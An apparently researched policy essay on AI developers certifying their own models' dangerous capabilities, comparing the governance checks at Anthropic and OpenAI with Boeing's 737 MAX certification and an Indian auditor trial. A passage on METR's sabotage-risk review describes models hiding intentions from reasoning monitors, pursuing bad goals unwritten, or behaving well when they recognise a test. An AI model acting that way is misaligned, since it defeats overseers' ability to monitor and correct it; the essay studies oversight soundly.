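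Caution can cost an AI developer a lot of money. When Amodei announced the pause on general releases in November 2026, he also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. If the delay set that growth back by six weeks, later revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of more than $2.5 billion over a quarter of that size. The true cost is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models.

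*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have concluded that the next model was very powerful, or that the pause would quiet the company's critics among AI safety advocates. One movement in a share price is weak evidence for either explanation, but it suggests that investors don't always react badly to caution.

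Anthropic's finding on AI-accelerated research may have been good for business too. The company filed it on November 10, the same day it launched its roadshow of presentations to possible investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Eight days later, it priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who believed in that plan would have been pleased to learn that AI was about to double Anthropic's pace of progress.

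The risk of lawsuits could also explain the timing. A company can be sued for selling shares without disclosing an important finding, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted this one in the prospectus. The finding was reasonable given METR's measurements, and there is no evidence that the share sale influenced it, although Anthropic did stand to gain from a positive verdict.

A developer may also gain politically from evidence that its own models are becoming dangerous. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development, and such evidence from Anthropic makes those laws easier to argue for. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra also served as an advertisement to security professionals, because it indicated how good the model was at hacking.

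### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these gains and costs could affect a decision. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit (*c*) and would prevent 20 units of harm (*h*) if the system is over the capability threshold. Society should require them when the expected harm they prevent exceeds their cost. This happens when the probability that the system is over the threshold exceeds *c*/*h*, or 5%.

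The developer pays the full cost of the safeguards, *c*, but bears only a share, *s*, of the harm, *h*. It may also gain something, *b*, from announcing that its system has crossed the capability threshold. It will add safeguards when the probability that the system has crossed the threshold exceeds (*c* − *b*)/(*s* × *h*). Suppose *c* is 5% of *h*, so that society would want safeguards at any probability above 5%. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and gains nothing from the announcement has a cutoff of 50%, so it would not add safeguards if it put the probability at 30%.

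| Developer's gain from announcing (*b*) | Calculation | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (a loss) | 1.5 ÷ 2 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 ÷ 2 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 ÷ 2 | 1% |

At 0.9, the developer's cutoff happens to equal society's. At 0.98, the developer acts on weaker evidence than society would want, and at 1 or more it would announce that the system had crossed the capability threshold regardless of the test results. A developer whose incentives happen to balance today could easily become biased if investors grew more or less excited about dangerous AI.

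Bearing a tenth of the harm is a plausible assumption. Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth, so if Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, caused $15 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a tenth of it as shareholders. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

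The calculation assumes that safeguards work perfectly and that society loses nothing else when a useful product arrives late. It leaves out rivals, who may take customers from a developer that acts alone. It also assumes that the people deciding care only about money. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and someone who believes that has strong personal reasons to be careful.

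The formula also assumes that a developer takes on new burdens when it makes an announcement. OpenAI attached no new restrictions to its research-intern announcement, so *c* was close to zero and any gain was a reason to make it. The same would be true of declaring AGI now that the Microsoft clause is almost certainly gone.

The calculation's most serious omission is that it takes the probability as given. In practice, the developer's own staff estimate it, so a company with the right cutoff could still reach the wrong verdict. The decision-makers' shareholdings, reporting lines, control over testing and power to amend the rule can bias that estimate or the decision based on it.

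### The deciders' shares

Anthropic's prospectus makes it easy to value the shares held by the people who decide its models' capability levels. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Amodei owned about 240.6 million shares at the end of September 2026, and Kaplan, who is probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), owned about 242.4 million. At $83 a share, each holding was worth about $20 billion. If a decision about a model's capability level moved the share price by 5%, each man would gain or lose about $1 billion.

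The seven co-founders together held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering. All the selling shareholders combined sold 23.6 million, so the co-founders kept more than 98% of their holdings even if they made all of those sales. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, which should weaken the motive of personal gain. The conflict remains, because someone who plans to give away billions still has a reason to want more to give.

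Anthropic disqualifies other people for much smaller interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's trustees as "financially disinterested". Under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation must have no financial interest in the company. Reviewers also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Under these rules, Amodei and Kaplan could not serve as outside reviewers of the reports they approve. Such a conflict is hard to avoid while executives make the decision, since almost anyone senior enough probably owns shares.

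### Reporting lines

Anthropic's in-house experts draft each Risk Report and send it to the company's executives. An expert who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release may be telling the chief executive that the company cannot sell a year's work. Kaplan's two jobs create a different problem, because he helps lead Anthropic's research as chief science officer and, as RSO, has to help judge whether that research has become dangerously fast.

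Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer then report their decision to a board chaired by Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. The family relationship alone would disqualify her as an outside reviewer. The co-founders will also control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, although the trustees can elect most of the directors.

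Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the company's leadership for reappointment, but pressure can also come from employees. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The signatories also rejected arguments that OpenAI was moving too fast without considering safety. Altman returned within five days. Directors who remember this may hesitate to support a finding that would threaten the company's growth, even if no executive pressures them.

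### Control over the tests

A developer can influence its verdict by choosing how to test and how to combine the results. Suppose it runs four independent tests, each with a 50% chance of flagging a model that is above the capability threshold. The developer will catch the model about 94% of the time if one flag is enough, but only about 6% of the time if all four are required. Both rules could sound sensible in a policy, so a developer that chose between them after seeing the results could get the verdict it wanted without falsifying any data.

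Fixed testing rules limit a developer's freedom to choose how it tests its own systems, but they go out of date. Anthropic's 2023 policy set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024, it replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. The new rule may well produce better tests, but an outsider could check a percentage much more easily than an estimate of how hard attackers will try.

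Anthropic had similar freedom when it declared that it had met its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its filters. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, but the bounties it used for comparison covered only biological weapons, which may be the right priority. Anthropic also decided for itself whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

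### The power to amend the rule

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The two people who apply the thresholds can therefore also propose changing them. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

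In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic openly listed changes to its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the previous report, then applied the new versions. Some of the year's amendments gave the executives less freedom. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trustees power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Still, when a company changes a threshold and then finds that it hasn't met the new one, readers will wonder what it would have found under the old wording. Anthropic could remove most of that doubt by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wordings the first time it applies a changed threshold.

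A developer can gain similar freedom by leaving a rule unwritten. OpenAI rated Astra Critical before publishing its standard for Critical safeguards, so it could judge Astra's protections without first relaxing a published standard.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own work

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how such conflicts can affect safety decisions even when a public regulator makes the final decision. An American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who act as its representatives. Boeing had roughly 1,500 of these representatives, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Boeing paid them and, under the rules in force from 2009, selected them.

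The delegated work included much of the assessment of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from one sensor on each plane repeatedly set off MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in September 2020, documented several cases in which these employees failed to pass important information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test,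 a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The committee also found that Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training requirements. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

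Despite these inquiries, regulators may still have good reasons to delegate. A committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a valuable part of it. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law that December, but required the FAA to approve new representatives and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

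Boeing's case is particularly worrying for anyone who expects the threat of financial losses to make a company judge its own products honestly. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. US officials then valued a life at roughly $10 million when weighing safety rules, which puts the deaths at less than $4 billion. By this crude measure, Boeing's losses exceeded the harm, yet it still misjudged the danger. The people making daily decisions faced immediate deadlines and training costs, while a crash probably seemed remote.

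The Boeing case differs from AI development in several ways. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to a regulator that could refuse to certify the plane, whereas Anthropic's RSO has no comparable duty. Aviation has detailed standards built up over decades, and a crash makes an error obvious, but AI developers are often unsure what their tests mean, and a wrong rating may never be discovered. Boeing also had almost nothing to gain by declaring MCAS hazardous, while an AI developer may benefit from an alarming rating. The Boeing evidence is therefore a better guide to how companies hide or overlook danger than to how they might exaggerate it.

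### The case for self-certification

The best argument for letting developers judge their own systems is that they can act quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it found it could not rule out Critical capability, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute published its results three months after the model's release. A rule that made OpenAI wait for an outside assessment before adding safeguards would have been worse than self-certification. However, a developer that can act quickly may choose not to. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold by July 15, 2026, nearly four months before the company announced that it had.

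Developers also have better access to their models than anyone else. They can test a model during training, examine its internal workings and see how their own staff use it. METR needed Anthropic's permission for its eleven-week study and still had only limited access to unreleased models. But access helps only if the developer checks the right things. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biological filters were not checking contractors' conversations, even though it had all the data it needed to discover this.

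The argument that developers should judge their own systems because they have the expertise is weaker than it was. The companies that build advanced models hold much of the knowledge needed to test them, and Anthropic notes that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of outside review it wants. But METR found serious flaws in Anthropic's survey of its researchers, and the AI Security Institute produced evidence on Astra that strengthened OpenAI's own evidence. Outside experts can do this work, though there may not be enough of them for every model.

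Developers have also used their expertise to work out rules that others could adopt. Eleven other companies introduced safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU. Governments would probably have taken longer to write workable rules without those examples.

Finally, supporters can argue that a developer's reputation will suffer if it gets a rating wrong. Anthropic evidently thinks reputation matters, since it listed damage to Amodei's among its business risks. The company has also stuck to its principles when doing so hurt it. It refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. In October 2026, Mowshowitz read the prospectus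 as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later the company unilaterally delayed training its next model.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered its contractors. Three months later, it sold shares for more than the expected price. The shares might have sold for even more without the lapse, but any effect on the price was too small to notice.

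A developer's reputation also doesn't suffer from a mistake that nobody discovers. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm and gained nothing from an announcement had a cutoff of 50%. If it expected to be held responsible only half the time, its share of the harm would in effect fall to a twentieth and its cutoff would rise to 100%, so it would add safeguards only once it was certain they were needed. Anthropic disclosed the contractor lapse itself, and it might never have faced any consequences if it had kept quiet.

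## Checks inside the company: trustees, board committees and staff

Executives are less likely to get away with a convenient rating if trustees, directors or colleagues can see the evidence and object. Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of its directors, OpenAI has a board committee that can block releases, and staff at both companies can report breaches of safety rules.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints it | Known use |
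|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Briefings, and Risk Reports once executives have approved them | A decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks | The trustees choose their successors | Electing directors |
| Anthropic's board | The same Risk Reports, and quarterly updates on alleged breaches | Any executive's decision | The trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote for three | No override on record |
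| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reports it requests from executives | Any model release | The OpenAI Foundation's board | No block on record |
| Staff | At Anthropic, Risk Reports with few or no redactions; at OpenAI, summaries of decisions on request | Nothing directly | The company | At OpenAI, forcing Altman's return in 2023 |

### What Anthropic's trustees can do

The lawyers who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Its current members specialise in other fields. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat as of October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal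 Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. Bernanke or Stubbs could easily have seen that a survey of 16 employees was weak evidence about AI research. But none of the four trustees is known mainly for testing AI models, so they may find it harder to tell whether Anthropic's tests drew out everything a model could do.

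Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it selects. Anthropic must also brief them regularly on training, test results and safeguards. The trustees can classify a report as "significantly redacted" on their opinion alone, which can make an outside review compulsory.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's rules require an outside review of the Risk Report due by February 2027, but the trustees could settle the question by using these powers to request one. There is no public sign that they have requested a review of any report.

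But a review can't stop a release, and the scaling policy gives the trustees no general veto over releases. If the trustees believed that Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had wrongly placed a model below a threshold, they would have to persuade the board to overrule the executives. They could replace the directors they elect if those directors refused. This might take weeks, and customers might already be using the model.

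The trust's influence also depends on filling its seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had given up its majority by leaving a fourth seat empty for at least four months after Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board had split three against three over withdrawing a model, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest.

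The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust appointed both, which should make the committee more independent of the founders. But the scaling policy's rules for approving Risk Reports do not mention the committee. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to refer decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

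The trust may have further powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic must also notify the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Selling customers access to a model might not count as a transfer, because the company keeps the weights.

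### The founders' votes and the trust's weak point

Anthropic completed its share sale on November 20, which brought a new voting structure into force (Anthropic, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. This share pays no dividends and is separate from the founders' ordinary shares. The founders could therefore give away nearly all their wealth, which would remove most of their financial conflict of interest, without losing control.

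If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders' votes cannot elect the trust's four directors, who can outvote the other three if they vote together.

But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that Anthropic planned to use the employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

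Before the share sale, a different group could also overrule the trust. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no provision for overruling the trust in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

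The new arrangement protects the trust well when the trustees agree with the founders. If outside shareholders demanded the release of a model that both Amodei and the trustees considered dangerous, they would have at most 49.9% of the ordinary vote. The trust is much weaker if it wants stronger safeguards than the founders do. A dispute over a capability rating would probably be of this kind, because Amodei approves the ratings, probably still with Kaplan, and both are founders. They could ask the other founders and the employees to help them overrule the trustees. The employees might refuse, and their votes would then protect the trust.

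Some scholars think trustees should be removable. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the stockholders' power over Anthropic's trust a "kill switch" and warn about what guardians of a company's mission may do without one. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

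In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that Anthropic's trustees would probably back off if investors strongly disliked their plans. Investor pressure should discourage reckless decisions, but it could also discourage trustees from pressing a sound objection to a capability rating if stronger safeguards would cost billions.

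### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports. The committee could therefore block a release it considered unwise without proving that the Safety Advisory Group had rated the model wrongly. This is a stronger formal power than any that Anthropic's trustees are publicly known to have.

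Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September, when the company made it independent of management. OpenAI then named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

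In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the LTBT's original trustees, joined the Foundation's board. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the business's board, so he does not have a director's duty to its shareholders. His appointment gives the Foundation's board more of the technical expertise that Anthropic's current trustees seem to lack.

The Preparedness Framework allows the committee to review decisions and require information from OpenAI's leaders. The committee therefore depends on executives to answer fully and on its members to know what to ask. OpenAI has published little about how many staff the committee has or how much time its members spend on the work.

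If four members each worked one day a week for the committee, they would have had about 16 working days in total between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release 27 days later. METR's study of Anthropic, which covered a single threshold, took nearly 140 working days. The committee could ask OpenAI's staff to do more of the analysis, but it would then be relying on the people whose work it is meant to check.

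Critics also doubt that the committee's parent board is independent enough. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement with California protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman himself selected the current board. But Fried worries that a future board could badly harm investors, because he thinks the directors face no more constraints than their predecessors did in 2023.

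There is no public record of the SSC blocking or delaying a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had put certain protections in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training in August 2026, and Anthropic paused general releases that November. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees forced either decision.

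The committee has no recorded veto, so outsiders have no example of it stopping something Altman wanted to do, which is when its power would matter most. This does not prove that the committee is weak. Executives may fix problems before it has to object, and a request for another week of testing would probably never become public.

### November 2023 as a test of a board's resolve

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they wanted him to stay at the company. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. Four days later, with nearly all the staff threatening to leave and investors pressing for Altman's return, they agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

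An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. The board was not making a capability determination. But trust matters for capability ratings too, because part-time directors learn about a model largely from executives. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Former directors also testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports.

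A board would probably find it easier to stand by a decision to withhold a model than a decision to dismiss a chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they gave staff little explanation and asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader. A board that withheld a model could publish the test results that worried it, and staff would only have to accept a delay. The board could also compromise by releasing the model to a small group of vetted customers, whereas a dismissal allows no similar compromise.

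However, the staff could still leave. In 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire them, so their threat to quit was credible and they would have lost little by carrying it out. If Altman publicly opposed a long halt and a rival offered jobs to everyone who disliked it, the directors could again face losing nearly all their employees. The board could probably sustain a delay of a few weeks backed by clear evidence, but probably not an indefinite halt based on a disputed forecast.

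A failed attempt could also weaken later checks. Jesse Fried points out that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors most concerned about safety and some leading safety researchers have left. He concludes that the board's attempt to make the company safer seems to have made it less safe. That may be too harsh, since researchers had other reasons to leave and the SSC did not exist in 2023. But directors considering a veto still have to think about who would replace them if it failed.

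If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's employees settled by threatening to resign. This could make a fight between the founders and trustees more orderly, but it would not make the trustees more likely to win.

### Staff who can read the evidence

Employees can also support a cautious rating or challenge one that seems too low. Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in each draft Risk Report, and it must pass their criticism to the board and trustees after the executives decide. The directors and trustees should then learn of any serious objection that the executives ignored. In October 2025, the company published a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team alongside a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

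Once a Risk Report is final, at least 200 employees must receive it without redactions, and all staff with regular security clearance get a version with very few redactions. Staff can compare these with the public version. For example, an employee who read both versions of the August 2026 report could have objected that "less than a factor of 2" described Anthropic's acceleration too reassuringly. There is no public sign that any employee raised this objection before METR suggested clearer wording in November.

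Staff who think Anthropic has broken its scaling policy can report this anonymously to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic published expanded reporting rules, which also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report and protect the person who made it from retaliation. It updates the board on reports every quarter and must tell the board promptly if it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk. The scaling policy does not require it to send these updates to the trustees. The policy also does not set out a special route for complaints about the chief executive, or require the director who hears a complaint about the RSO to be independent of management. Dario and Daniela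 Amodei are both directors, so naming an independent director to hear these complaints would be a simple improvement. No employee's report is publicly known to have changed a capability determination at Anthropic.

OpenAI's staff can report breaches of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The framework lets them ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, but it has no equivalent of the rule that 200 people must see an unredacted report. A summary may show that the group had doubts about a model, but it is much less useful for checking whether those doubts were justified.

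Staff may also want to warn the public, and both companies have used contracts that could discourage this. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's RSO, acknowledged that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though it had never tied them to earned shares. He said the company was removing them.

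Anthropic's current policy bars non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If the company offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, anyone who signs it must be free to disclose that the clause exists. Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, so an employee who thinks Anthropic has rated a model's capabilities too low can say so publicly but probably can't publish the redacted figures that would show why.

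## Checks from outside: reviewers, regulators and investors

Like an employee, an outside reviewer can't publish what Anthropic has redacted, but can tell the public whether the missing material matters. Anthropic has written rules for this kind of review and tried the process with METR in 2025.

### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic must get a review when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic has found to be over the automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report.

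The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the trustees can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the executives can't prevent that finding. But only the company can conclude that a model is highly capable. If it wrongly placed a model below the threshold, it would avoid the compulsory review that might expose the mistake. The trustees can still request a review themselves. METR also reviewed parts of both 2026 Risk Reports before Anthropic had found that it met the threshold, although the rule didn't require it.

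Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must have experience testing AI for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and the policy advises against teams whose revenue and reputation "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this wording would still allow a firm that got 90% of its income from AI developers.

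Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and trustees, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved it. The company hopes to complete reviews before the board and trustees see the report, but does not yet require this.

Reviewers can read everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The company may divide a report among several reviewers as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This makes it easier to use specialists, but a biologist and a security expert who read different chapters could miss a problem that only someone who read both would notice.

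Anthropic decides what to cut from the public version. Reviewers then comment on whether the cuts are reasonable and whether any cut affects the reviewers' disagreements with the company. They may publish any criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

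### What METR found in the 2025 pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. A small METR team began work on August 20, 2025, with a full draft of the report, and published its review on October 28. The team also saw sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy.

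METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or explain each one. One assumption concerned the reasoning that the models write out before they answer, which monitors can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions rather than drop them. Anthropic first indicated that it had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

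This is the pilot's best evidence that outside review is useful. Anthropic could have checked its answer from the start, but corrected it only after an outsider questioned it. The final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier issues.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought parts of the argument were overconfident. Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without writing about it, for example, or recognise an alignment test and behave well during it. METR discounted these worries partly because the model's abilities were limited, so a similar argument would be less reassuring for a stronger model.

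METR could not check everything. It asked to interview staff who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, in case those answers misrepresented anything. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished. It found no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring at best. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute.

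METR judged the redactions justified on balance, and Anthropic added some detail to the public version at METR's suggestion. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. The redactions in this pilot were small. They were much larger in METR's 2026 study of research acceleration, so readers of that study had to rely far more on METR's word.

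### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to invite it again. A trial in another industry shows how much such arrangements can matter. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly selected 233 of 473 factories to be audited under new rules. These factories were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own, and the auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second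 year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, which are fine solids such as soot, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if they had measured honestly. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused the false reports.

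The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. It also doesn't show that METR softens its findings. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR publicly criticised the company's survey of 16 employees. But METR has acknowledged that it could lose access by criticising developers, and a commercial reviewer that relied on developers' fees would have a stronger reason to please them.

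Developers could copy much of the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewers. Anthropic's trustees could choose reviewers themselves instead of approving the company's choice. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney, but no instrument measures whether the risk of sabotage is "very low". A second team could at least rerun a sample of the tests.

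Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified reviewers who are independent of the developers. This pool is small, and people leave it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how governments can verify developers' claims, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

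California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own framework legally binding. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds, and must comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state does not set the thresholds or decide whether a model has crossed them.

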